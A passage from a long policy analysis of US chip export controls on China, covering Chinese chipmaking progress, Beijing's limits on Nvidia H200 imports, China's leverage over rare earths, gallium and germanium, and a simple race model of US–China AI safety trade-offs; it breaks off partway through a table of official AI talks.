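But controls on chipmaking machines also protect Chinese machine makers from foreign competition, just as controls on chips protect Huawei. The first Chinese immersion DUV machines reached chip factories in July 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters factory validation* (2026) reports that Shanghai Aishengna had delivered five, which the factories were still testing. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the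 earliest'* (2026). Another Shanghai company, SMEE, says that more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking systems are now Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026).

Five machines on trial don't yet disprove the forecast, and the supply chain around them is still largely foreign. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, notes that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion machines need. EUV is further off. A Chinese start-up has shown a 15-watt light source, while ASML's commercial sources produce several hundred watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the Chinese source three to five years from mass production, and a light source is only one part of the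 machine. An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* compares China's progress to ASML's in that year. ASML's customers began mass production with EUV about fifteen years later, though China has the advantage of knowing that the technology works.

Huawei is also investing where the controls are weakest. It plans to stack processors to fit more transistors into the same area, and BIS does not restrict most of the machines that bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Here the controls seem to have changed the direction of Chinese investment as well as its speed. Huawei does not expect to use stacking in an Ascend chip before 2030.

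### What was China doing before 2022?

China's government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, aimed to have 70% of core components and basic materials made domestically within ten years. Both came before any major American action against Chinese chip companies.

Some of China's advances in chips also came before October 2022. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, and by July 2022 analysts had found that SMIC was selling a 7-nanometre-class chip. These products weaken the claim that the 2022 controls created the industry. They are weaker evidence against the broader claim that American pressure spurred it, because Washington had cut off the Chinese company ZTE in 2018, restricted Huawei in 2019 and put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020.

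The national fund gives a rough comparison of state spending before and after the controls:

| Round of the national chip fund | Size (billion yuan) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 | – |
| 2019 | 204 | 47% |
| 2024 | 344 | 69% |

If the fund's third round had grown by 47% like the second, it would have been about 300 billion yuan. It was actually 44 billion yuan (roughly $6 billion) larger, which is a crude estimate of what the 2022 controls added. Three rounds are too few to establish a trend, the 2019 round may have been a response to the pressure on ZTE and Huawei, and the fund doesn't include local subsidies, tax breaks and cheap loans. Still, the estimate doesn't suggest that Beijing suddenly became interested in chips in 2022.

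Chip orders changed much more than this measure of state spending. Before the controls, Chinese companies overwhelmingly chose Nvidia. By September 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu was saying that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). The research firm TrendForce had projected that Chinese suppliers would take about half of the country's high-end market this year, according to Tom's Hardware. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect the share to rise much further.

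Part of the increase would have happened without the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls, and demand for AI chips then rose everywhere. TrendForce expected China's high-end market to grow by more than 60% in 2026. If Chinese suppliers only kept their share of that market, their sales would also grow by about 60%, but DIGITIMES expects them to grow by 136%. The two firms may define the market differently, but the comparison suggests that rising demand accounts for nearly half of this year's growth and the replacement of foreign chips accounts for the rest.

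Government restrictions are the most likely cause of that switch, since Epoch AI notes that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports only a correlation between the controls and faster Chinese chip production. Most of the restrictions on Nvidia's leading chips were American until the end of 2025, but in 2026 Beijing's own restrictions became at least as important.

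### Why did Beijing turn down the H200?

After the US reopened sales of the H200 to China, Beijing kept most of the chips out. In July 2026, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that companies had to explain why a Chinese chip would not suffice. The total might be under 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). The first deliveries came in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

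Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's licensed sales over two quarters came to at most about $3.3 billion. If that covered all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for at most about $5,500, a small fraction of the normal price. Either the stockpile is smaller than reported or Nvidia had not counted most of it as sales to China.

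Critics of the controls can argue that American policy made Chinese officials unwilling to depend on Nvidia. After Washington's reversals on the H20, a company that planned its data centres around the H200 had reason to fear losing its supplier. Beijing also cited cybersecurity. Before 2022, Beijing let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips, even though Made in China 2025 was already in force. ChinaTalk estimates that they bought nearly 200,000 A100s between 2020 and the first controls.

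A defender of the controls would answer that Beijing was protecting a young industry, as it had long intended to. In 2020 there was little to protect because Huawei could not have supplied the market. By 2026 it could supply a good part of it, and large imports of H200s would have taken its customers. The details of the policy fit this explanation well. Officials asked buyers to justify not using a Chinese chip, and they allowed companies to use more H200s abroad, where the chips would not take space in domestic data centres. If officials had mainly feared losing access to American chips, they might have stockpiled them instead, as Chinese companies did with foreign memory in 2024.

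Protectionism is probably the better explanation of Beijing's motive, but the controls are still partly responsible. Without them, Huawei would have had fewer customers and less experience running their models, and refusing the H200 would have hurt Chinese developers more. The controls made an old policy easier to carry out, though Beijing still couldn't do so completely and eased its restrictions in July when developers ran short of compute.

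Lifting the American controls would therefore not necessarily restore the old dependence. China's commerce ministry declared its "firm opposition" to the remote access rule in November (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*). At the time, Beijing was still holding back H200s that Washington had approved. Chinese officials seem to want access to American compute while keeping the home market for Chinese companies.

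### Are the critics or the defenders right?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls may have weakened America's lead by forcing China to build a cheap, open and self-sufficient set of AI technologies. Chatham House doubts that chips are a permanent chokepoint, and cites Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 phone that American controls failed to prevent. Defenders of the controls point to the limits of Chinese hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed only 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. DIGITIMES attributes China's small share of the world market to low yields, unstable memory supplies and the dominance of Nvidia's software.

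"Self-sufficient" is too strong a word for China's chip industry, whose leading chip of 2025 contained Taiwanese processors and Korean memory. Low yields and memory shortages show that China is behind, but they don't refute the critics' main point, that it is less far behind than it would have been without the controls. Both can be true because the controls affect different stages of the industry differently.

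The critics' case is strongest in software and sales. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, attributes Nvidia's retreat to both geopolitics and the drive for self-reliance. Each developer that moves to Ascend finds faults that Huawei can fix, and the improved software makes it easier for the next developer to move. Epoch AI, which thinks the controls have worked overall, describes this effect as real but early. The defenders' case is strongest in manufacturing, where a control directly caused the memory shortage, which Huawei has no quick way to get around.

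Restricting only finished chips would probably have been the worst policy for keeping China dependent on foreign technology. The US also restricted chipmaking machines and memory, but late enough that Huawei could rely on stockpiles for two years. If Epoch AI is right that the stockpiles will run out in 2026, China's chip output over the next two years will be a much better test of whether the controls sped up its chip industry than anything so far.

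### How much compute could escape American control?

The US can't block Huawei from selling an Ascend chip in Shenzhen by refusing a license, and the Chip Security Act would not require a tracker on it. As such chips become a larger part of world output, any safety scheme that relies on US export law will cover a smaller share of the world's compute.

Chinese-designed chips probably provide about 3% of the AI compute made in 2026. Huawei accounts for 880,000 H100-equivalents. In ChinaTalk's earlier count, Huawei provided nearly four-fifths of the compute in Chinese-designed chips. If that proportion still holds, the total for all Chinese makers is about 1.1 million. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. If Nvidia also provides 52% of the world's AI compute, world output is about 45 million H100-equivalents and the Chinese share is 2.5%. If Nvidia were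 the only foreign maker, the Chinese share would be nearly 5%.

The share in later years depends on how fast Chinese output grows relative to everyone else's:

share after n years = s × gⁿ ÷ (1 − s + s × gⁿ)

Here s is the starting share and g is the relative growth each year. If Chinese output doubles relative to the rest, g is 2. This illustration is not a forecast:

| Assumption | 2026 | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
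|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute, doubling | 3% | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Share of compute, growing 1.4 times | 3% | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| Share of chips, doubling | 13% | 23% | 37% | 54% |

The figure of 1.4 is how much the number of Ascend chips grew relative to Nvidia's between 2025 and 2026. The last row uses DIGITIMES's count of chips, which would matter to inspectors because a slow chip takes as much effort to find as a fast one.

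If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would fall from nearly 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1% in 2028, and American coverage would improve for a while. Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, so a rapid loss of coverage is more likely towards the end of the decade than in the next two years.

The US could still slow production of those chips, because SMIC's factories depend on foreign machines, spare parts and materials. But this would not help it find chips that Huawei had already delivered.

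Even a small share of world output can be a large amount of compute. Huawei's 2026 chips amount to roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, excluding the Ascend 950PR, which it designed for running models. On paper, that is enough for about fifteen simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 operations each. Weaker software would reduce the number, but the US government would have to learn about any of these runs from its intelligence agencies or from the Chinese government.

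## How does China's hold on rare earths, gallium and germanium limit the controls?

China refines most of the world's rare earths and produces almost all of its gallium. Since 2023 it has responded to American and allied restrictions by controlling exports of these materials and germanium. The threat of shortages led Washington to suspend one export rule and probably helped bring the H20 chip back to the Chinese market. But Washington still hasn't allowed sales of the best AI chips to China, and the threat did not stop the remote access rule of November 2026.

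### What are the materials for?

AI processors consist mainly of silicon, so a gallium shortage would not directly stop TSMC from making them. Manufacturers use gallium in compounds such as gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, which can switch faster or withstand higher voltages than silicon. In *Gallium*, a summary for the US Geological Survey (USGS), Schnebele (2026) attributes 73% of American gallium use to integrated circuits, including chips for weapons, telecommunications and high-performance computers. Most of the rest goes into lasers, LEDs and other optical devices.

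A little germanium in the core of a glass fibre helps keep light inside, and data centres depend on such fibres to move data. Germanium also lets infrared light through, so arms manufacturers use it for the lenses of thermal cameras. Fibre and infrared optics are germanium's two largest uses in the United States, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026).

Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals, and most of their value comes from magnets. *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions*, an IMF working paper by Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues (2026), reports that four of the metals account for 96% of the market's value but only 23% of its weight. Neodymium and praseodymium make the magnets strong, and small amounts of dysprosium and terbium keep them strong when they get hot. Electric cars, wind turbines, missiles and some chipmaking machines contain these magnets.

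An embargo would therefore hurt American carmakers and arms manufacturers sooner than AI developers. China's leverage over the chip controls comes mostly from the damage it could do to the rest of the American economy.

### Why does China dominate?

Rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust but hard to separate from one another. Separating them takes hundreds of chemical steps and a lot of energy, and it causes pollution. Bogmans and colleagues report that China's share of light rare earth mining fell from 97% in 2010 to 58% in 2024 as other countries opened mines. But China still refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

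Companies recover gallium mainly while processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and germanium mainly while processing zinc. Bauxite contains only about 50 grams of gallium per tonne, so nobody mines it for the gallium. If the price of gallium doubles, an aluminium company won't process twice as much bauxite, although it might install equipment to recover more of the gallium already passing through its plant. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany all stopped primary gallium production between 2013 and 2016, and China now accounts for 99% of it.

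| Material | Important uses | China's position | Average price per kg, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Radio and power chips, lasers | 99% of primary production | $580 (American imports) |
| Germanium metal | Optical fibre, infrared lenses | Leading producer; no reliable figure for its share | $4,100 (Europe) |
| Dysprosium oxide | Heat-resistant magnets | Over 90% of all rare-earth refining | $239 |
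| Terbium oxide | Heat-resistant magnets | Source of all American imports, 2021–24 | $1,010 |

The figures for dysprosium and terbium come from Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, another USGS summary.

### From licences to a copy of the American rule

China introduced its controls in four rounds, each soon after a move by the United States or an ally.

| Date | Chinese measure | What had just happened |
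|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for exports of gallium and germanium, from 1 August | The Netherlands restricted more chipmaking machines |
| 3 December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory |
| 4 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them | President Trump raised tariffs on most trading partners |
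| 9 October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign-made goods | BIS extended its Entity List to affiliates of listed companies |

The timing of China's mineral controls suggests retaliation, though Beijing says they serve national security and non-proliferation. Three of the rounds followed export restrictions and one followed tariffs, so dropping the chip controls would not remove every reason for China to restrict mineral exports.

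Under China's 2024 ban, set out in Announcement No. 46, exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials with possible military uses are "not to be permitted in principle", according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (王, 2026). In the announcement, China also threatened legal action against anyone, in any country, who passed the Chinese materials on to American buyers.

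The October 2025 rules went much further. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists six notices, of which Announcement No. 61 was the most ambitious. Under it, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets and other rare-earth goods if listed Chinese materials made up at least 0.1% of their value. A German company selling $1,000 of magnets to South Korea could need Beijing's permission because they contained $1 of Chinese dysprosium. American law sets its threshold for controlled content at 25% for most destinations. The announcement also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as the foreign direct product rule covers chips made with American technology.

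Under Announcement No. 61, Chinese officials would also decide case by case on rare earths meant for logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, the machines and materials for making either, or AI with potential military uses. TSMC's AI processors and ASML's machines fall into these categories. Beijing could have demanded from the two companies' suppliers the kind of end-use information that BIS demands from a company exporting H100s.

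The rules on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, but the two governments agreed a truce first. China has therefore never had to show that it could trace small amounts of rare earths, such as dysprosium, through foreign factories.

### The truce and its extension

Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China then suspended the October rules for a year and, separately, the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Washington lowered some tariffs and suspended the affiliates rule it had published at the end of September.

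The affiliates rule applied Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. While the rule is suspended, a listed Chinese company can often buy American goods through a subsidiary that is not on the list. The suspension probably matters more for parts and materials that the general rules don't restrict than for advanced AI chips, because any buyer with a Chinese parent already needs a licence for those chips.

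The two governments described the bargain differently. A White House fact sheet of 1 November 2025 announced the "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023. But Johnston reports that China's April 2025 licensing rules for rare earths were still in force that December, though China had begun to issue general licences to selected exporters. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that China also kept its ban on sales of these and other sensitive goods to American military users. The truce removed the newest controls, but Beijing could still slow the supply of the most important magnet materials by delaying licences.

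Most of the suspensions were due to end around 10 November 2026. On 9 November, each side announced it would extend its suspensions to 10 January 2027. The American notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), gives no policy reason. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, says China's commerce ministry gave no details beyond the new date. China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) presents as a result of the latest trade talks.

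The remote access rule tested the truce a week later. On 17 November, the day after BIS announced the rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect two days later, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. On 24 November, Beijing extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban to 27 January 2027. As of 5 December, China did not appear to have retaliated by restricting minerals.

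### What have China's controls cost?

China's export licensing disrupted supplies even before it imposed a ban. China reported virtually no germanium exports in August and September 2023, the first two months of licensing, according to USGS's *Germanium* (2024). USGS's *Gallium* (2025) records that the price of gallium in China rose 75%, from $240 to $420 per kilogram, between June 2023 and October 2024 as stocks elsewhere ran down.

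China's December 2024 ban had a clear effect on germanium. American imports of the metal fell from 21,000 kg in 2024 to an estimated 7,000 kg in 2025, and the European price doubled. Companies imported more germanium dioxide, mostly made outside China, so the total germanium content of imports fell by only about a quarter. Tolcin thinks buyers of the dioxide were mainly trying to buy before possible tariffs on Canadian goods took effect.

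American gallium imports rose under the same ban, from 11,000 kg to an estimated 25,000 kg. Producers outside China, in Japan and Russia, made only about 9,000 kg of new gallium in 2025, so at least 16,000 kg of the imports must have been Chinese gallium, recycled material or old stock. Some may have come directly from China after it lifted the ban in November. Much of the rest probably came through third countries, since Canada, Japan and Germany were already major suppliers, but Schnebele gives no breakdown by country for 2025.

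*Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024), a USGS study led by Nedal Nassar, modelled how shortages would spread through American industry if China stopped exporting both metals. It estimated a loss of $3.4 billion, or about 0.01% of the American economy, with a range from $1.7 billion to $9 billion. Gallium accounted for $3.1 billion of the loss. According to USGS, makers of semiconductor devices would bear more than 40% of the loss, and prices would rise by more than 150% for gallium and 26% for germanium.

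Prices have moved in almost the opposite way to the model's predictions. Between 2023 and 2025, the average price of American gallium imports rose by 59%, while the European price of germanium nearly tripled. The gallium forecast assumed a complete stop to Chinese exports, but gallium kept arriving, so a smaller rise was to be expected. But a partial restriction on germanium raised its price far more than the model predicted for a complete one, which suggests that the $0.4 billion estimate for germanium is too low.

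Rare-earth licensing did more damage within weeks. Bogmans and colleagues describe a sharp slowdown in Chinese magnet exports between April and June 2025 and reports of shortages in the United States, Europe and India. Carmakers and defence companies suffered most because they keep few parts in stock. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for about a week in May. The European price of yttrium, a rare earth used in jet engines and chipmaking, rose by up to 4,400% during the year.

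Magnet exports then recovered and were soon growing by more than 10% a year, according to Bogmans and colleagues. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), another Reuters report, says rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier levels in November 2026. Both may be correct, because the IMF paper counts magnets sold to every country, while Reuters was listing what China had yet to deliver to the United States.

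A long interruption would be much worse. The IMF models a permanent 80% fall in supplies of rare earths and magnets. Within the first year, American GDP is 1.5% lower, a loss of about $435 billion in a $29 trillion economy, and car production falls by 9%. The GDP loss is over a hundred times the USGS estimate for gallium and germanium together, although the two models work differently. It also far exceeds the annual world markets for rare-earth oxides ($6 billion) and magnets ($25 billion).

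The loss is so large because companies can't quickly switch to other materials. Bogmans and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.015 between rare earths and other materials. If rare earths doubled in relative price, companies would use only about 1% less of them, since 2^(−0.015) ≈ 0.99. For most other inputs they assume an elasticity of 0.8, so the same doubling would cut use by about 43%. A car factory that stops for lack of magnets also stops buying steel and tyres, so the shortage spreads. If companies have more than five years to find substitutes, the countries in the model lose almost nothing.

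### How fast could others replace Chinese supplies?

Replacing Chinese gallium should be cheap. American companies use about 19,000 kg of the metal a year, which costs $11 million at the 2025 import price. Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Ukraine have idle plants with an estimated capacity of 100,000 kg, but it is unclear how quickly they could restart. China also has 700,000 kg of unused capacity, so it could undercut any new producer. A government could protect new producers by guaranteeing them a price. Paying three times the 2025 price for all the gallium American companies use would cost an extra $22 million a year, far less than the $3.1 billion the USGS estimates a cut-off would cost. In November 2025 the US Department of War gave $29.9 million towards a demonstration plant in Louisiana.

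Germanium already has producers outside China, including in Canada, Belgium and Germany. A mine in Alaska supplies concentrate to a Canadian refinery, and a mine in Tennessee that used to produce germanium has been closed since November 2023. Recycling and a different type of glass can reduce the need for new germanium in infrared optics. But the rise in price since 2023 suggests these alternatives can't expand quickly.

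Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium will take longest to source outside China. Building a separation plant requires billions of dollars, years of permitting and specialists whom few other countries have. At least five companies were developing separation capacity in the United States in 2025, but Johnston reports that none had reached sustained commercial production. The US government lent $150 million for a separation plant in California and approved $465 million for a mine in Brazil. An Australian producer planned another plant in Malaysia.

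The dependence matters most for these metals. The Department of the Interior (2025) ranked 84 minerals by the likely cost of a supply disruption, weighted by its probability. Five rare earths were in the top ten, along with gallium (sixth) and germanium (seventh). China had begun requiring export licences for all five rare earths that April.

Each time China uses its controls, it gives other countries a stronger reason to reduce their dependence on Chinese supplies. Bogmans and colleagues cite research showing that the rare earth export quotas China imposed in 2010 led foreign manufacturers to develop ways of using less of these materials. American chip controls have similarly increased Chinese demand for Huawei's chips.

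### Can China bargain the chip controls away?

The events of 2025 give some support to the view that China can use its hold on these minerals to get the controls loosened. In May, after magnet supplies had fallen, BIS restricted sales of chip design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after the two governments agreed to get supplies moving again. Later that month Lutnick linked H20 sales to the rare earth talks. In November BIS suspended the affiliates rule, and about a month later Trump announced the H200 sales. The administration also had commercial reasons for reopening chip sales, so China's minerals may not have been decisive in every case. But an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group told Reuters that Beijing had gained "the easing of the technology embargo" without giving Washington much in return.

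China's hold on rare earths is a reason to worry about relying on the controls for AI safety. If inspectors found that China was breaking an AI agreement and Washington cut off chips in response, Beijing could stop licensing exports of rare-earth magnets, and American car factories might close within weeks. The president would then have to explain to laid-off workers why a Chinese training run mattered more than their jobs.

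But China won much less on chips in 2026. Washington did not open sales of Blackwell chips, and it imposed the remote access rule despite Beijing's threat. The measures China's pressure most clearly reversed were all recent. The affiliates rule was about six weeks old when BIS suspended it, and the software restriction had lasted about as long. The older controls on chipmaking machines stayed in place. A new safety measure would therefore be most vulnerable in its first months, before companies and officials had adapted to it.

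China also has reasons for restraint. Reuters reports that Beijing wants stable relations with Washington and fulfills its promises gradually, holding back some concessions in case Washington gets tougher. An embargo would use up that leverage and hasten the search for other suppliers.

### Could mutual leverage make a bargain hold?

The two governments have mostly avoided large steps since the truce, and neither ended it over the measures they took in June 2026. On 8 June the Pentagon expanded its list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. Two weeks later China put export controls on ten American companies, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials. *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response* (Kok, 2026) describes this as tit for tat. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* judged the controls largely symbolic for magnet exports,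 although they could raise costs for American rare-earth projects.

The truce encourages this restraint because the suspended rules return automatically unless each government renews the suspension, so neither has to take a dramatic step to punish the other. An AI agreement could work the same way, with chip sales and mineral licences that lapse unless both sides confirm every few months that the other has complied.

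Whether that would deter cheating depends on how much a cheat would expect to lose:

expected penalty = chance of detection and punishment × loss from punishment

If the United States saw a 50% chance of losing $435 billion to a rare earth embargo, its expected loss would be about $218 billion. That might deter a breach that only helped one American company earn more, but it would be less likely to deter officials who thought a secret training run could give them a lasting military advantage.

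A magnet embargo would do the most damage in its first year, then less as companies adapted. A chip embargo would do little at first, because China would keep running the chips it had, but it would hurt more as those chips became outdated. China would therefore have more leverage in a short crisis, while the United States might have more in a long one, provided Huawei still couldn't make enough chips.

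China also needs its minerals as leverage in several other disputes. When Trump and Xi met in November, they discussed AI, trade and oil, and Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan. If Beijing stopped magnet exports over Taiwan, it would have little leverage left to punish a breach of an AI agreement, and Washington might respond by no longer complying with it.

Either government could also prepare for the penalty before it cheated. Johnston lists no American government stockpile of heavy rare earths as of early 2026. The world market for rare-earth magnets is worth about $25 billion a year, so the United States could store several years' supply for much less than the $435 billion an embargo might cost it.

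## Do the controls make a US–China race worse?

Fear of losing chips or minerals may lead a government to keep a promise about AI, but only if it is willing to make one. Critics argue that the chip controls make China less willing because they treat AI as a contest that only one country can win. The history of official talks gives this argument limited support. Beijing does not appear to have called off AI talks over the controls, and the rivalry predates them. But the controls have given Chinese officials a lasting grievance, and Washington has shown little sign of relaxing while it is ahead.

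### Are export controls "AI safety"?

In a post called "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'", the researcher Zilan Qian says she thinks the label makes people in China trust safety researchers less. Some American researchers had told Chinese nationals about their work on export controls, assuming their listeners would support it. Qian answers with the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their position. If Chinese scientists come to see "AI safety" as a polite name for keeping China behind, they have less reason to listen when the same Americans want to discuss how to test a dangerous model.

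A reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, argues that AI becomes more dangerous as more people can build powerful systems, and that the controls reduce that number whatever officials intended. But it agrees that Americans shouldn't expect Chinese help. A Chinese scientist may want very few people to control powerful AI and still object to a policy under which all of them are American.

The reply also argues that containment and engagement can continue side by side, because different organisations do each. The US government restricts chips, while groups such as METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, talk to Chinese developers. The reply compares this to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons while cooperating on the safety of nuclear power. The comparison is a little too favourable to the chip controls, since most countries accepted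 the nuclear rules by treaty and China never agreed to the chip controls.

The reply concedes to Qian that stopping Chinese companies from developing frontier models hampers engagement unnecessarily. As a compromise, it suggests that Washington block chip sales but let those companies rent computing power through the cloud, with monitoring for dangerous work. In 2026, American policy moved in the opposite direction, opening sales of the H200 and then restricting large-scale renting.

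Qian's objection is convincing as advice about what to say to Chinese colleagues, but the label doesn't determine whether the controls reduce danger. The motives of the officials who run the controls do matter in the long run. Soon after the Biden controls began, some supporters of compute governance worried that they would eventually part ways with these officials, who wanted to hold back Chinese technology.

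The case for easing the controls is strongest if superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is close. On the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler argues that this would call for an immediate international pause. Competition between the United States and China is the most likely obstacle to a pause, so alesziegler thinks both countries should avoid hostile steps over AI. On this view, withholding chips makes sense only to someone confident that superintelligence built in a democracy would turn out well.

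alesziegler also doubts that China would accept an agreement that left it behind. If so, the controls could defeat their own purpose, because the further they set China back, the larger the lead Washington would have to give up to reach equal terms.

Defenders of the controls reply that China will agree to pause only if it expects to lose the race otherwise, so they think Washington should give up its advantage only as part of an agreement. They add that the controls have already damaged relations, so lifting them would give up the benefit without restoring trust. Beijing gave this argument some support when it kept out most of the H200 chips that Washington had decided to allow. China would rather make its own chips, so offering to sell them is unlikely to win much goodwill.

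### A race in numbers

"Racing to the Precipice" (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of this problem. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and the more it gave up for safety, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster for everyone.

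The outcome depends partly on how much each team minds another team winning, which the model represents as a hostility level from 0 to 1. At 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to build a safe AI as to build one itself, while at 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose an American team is three months ahead of a Chinese one, and each knows the other's position. A fully safe AI would take ten months longer to build than a reckless one, and taking half the precautions would add five months. Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. Hostility between the teams is 0.6, so each values its rival's safe success at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

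If the American team chooses a safety level of 0.5, it spends five months on precautions, two more than its lead. The Chinese team can then win only by spending less than two months on precautions, which means a safety level just under 0.2. Winning that way is worth slightly less than 0.2 to it, while losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to reduce its precautions further.

If the American team chose 0.7 instead, the Chinese team could win with a safety level of almost 0.4. Losing would be worth only 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so it would try to overtake. The American team therefore can't safely go above 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. More generally:

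leader's safety = lead ÷ (delay for full safety × hostility), up to a maximum of 1

The chip controls can change both the lead and the hostility:

| Situation | Lead (months) | Hostility | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Controls lengthen the lead | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Controls lengthen the lead and raise hostility | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 50% |
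| Controls only raise hostility | 3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Controls lengthen the lead, and hostility goes from 0.9 to its maximum | 4.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 55% |

The controls reduce the danger in this example if they lengthen the lead by a larger percentage than they raise hostility. In the last row, where relations were already terrible (hostility of 0.9), the chance of disaster before the controls was 67%. Hostility has little room to rise from there, so a longer lead reduces the danger even if relations get as bad as they can. The same controls could increase the danger between countries that had been on fairly good terms.

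If closing off China's workarounds extended the American lead to nine months, as Parekh suggests, the lead would grow by at least half. Rising hostility could cancel that gain only if it started at two-thirds of its maximum or less. Nobody has measured hostility, though, and the figure of ten months for full safety is invented.

In this example, it is the Chinese team's hostility that limits the American team, because the Chinese team is the follower and might gamble to avoid losing. Export controls aimed at China are very likely to increase that hostility. They are also meant to slow the Chinese team, and we can't tell from the model which effect is larger.

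Armstrong and his colleagues found that adding teams generally increases the danger too, which favours controls that keep newcomers out. But the controls do nothing about the race between American developers, so the two-team example fits best if governments take over the decisions, or if the US government refuses to regulate its own companies for fear of China.

The model's most surprising result is that information can make the race more dangerous. Teams that know how close the race is have more reason to take risks than teams that are guessing. Former American officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) see insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities as one of the benefits of AI talks, but in this model that insight could increase the danger. However, the model leaves out agreements, which governments can't check without information.

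It also leaves out sabotage. A long lead makes the leader safer only if the follower accepts it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that either government might attack the data centres involved if it thought the other was about to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. That threat could make a large lead more dangerous than a small one.

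In practice, the leading country does not have to spend its lead on safety. By September 2026, four years of controls had not made the US feel secure enough to slow down. President Trump said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

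### Did talks stop when the controls tightened?

The timing of official US–China talks on AI fits poorly with the claim that the controls make cooperation much harder. If that claim were right, the talks should have suffered when Washington tightened the controls and recovered when it relaxed them.

| Date | Official US–China contact on AI | What was happening to the chip controls |
|---|---|---|
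| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree in California to hold government talks on AI | BIS had tightened them four weeks earlier |
| 14 May 2024 | First talks, in Geneva | The October 2023 limits remained in force |
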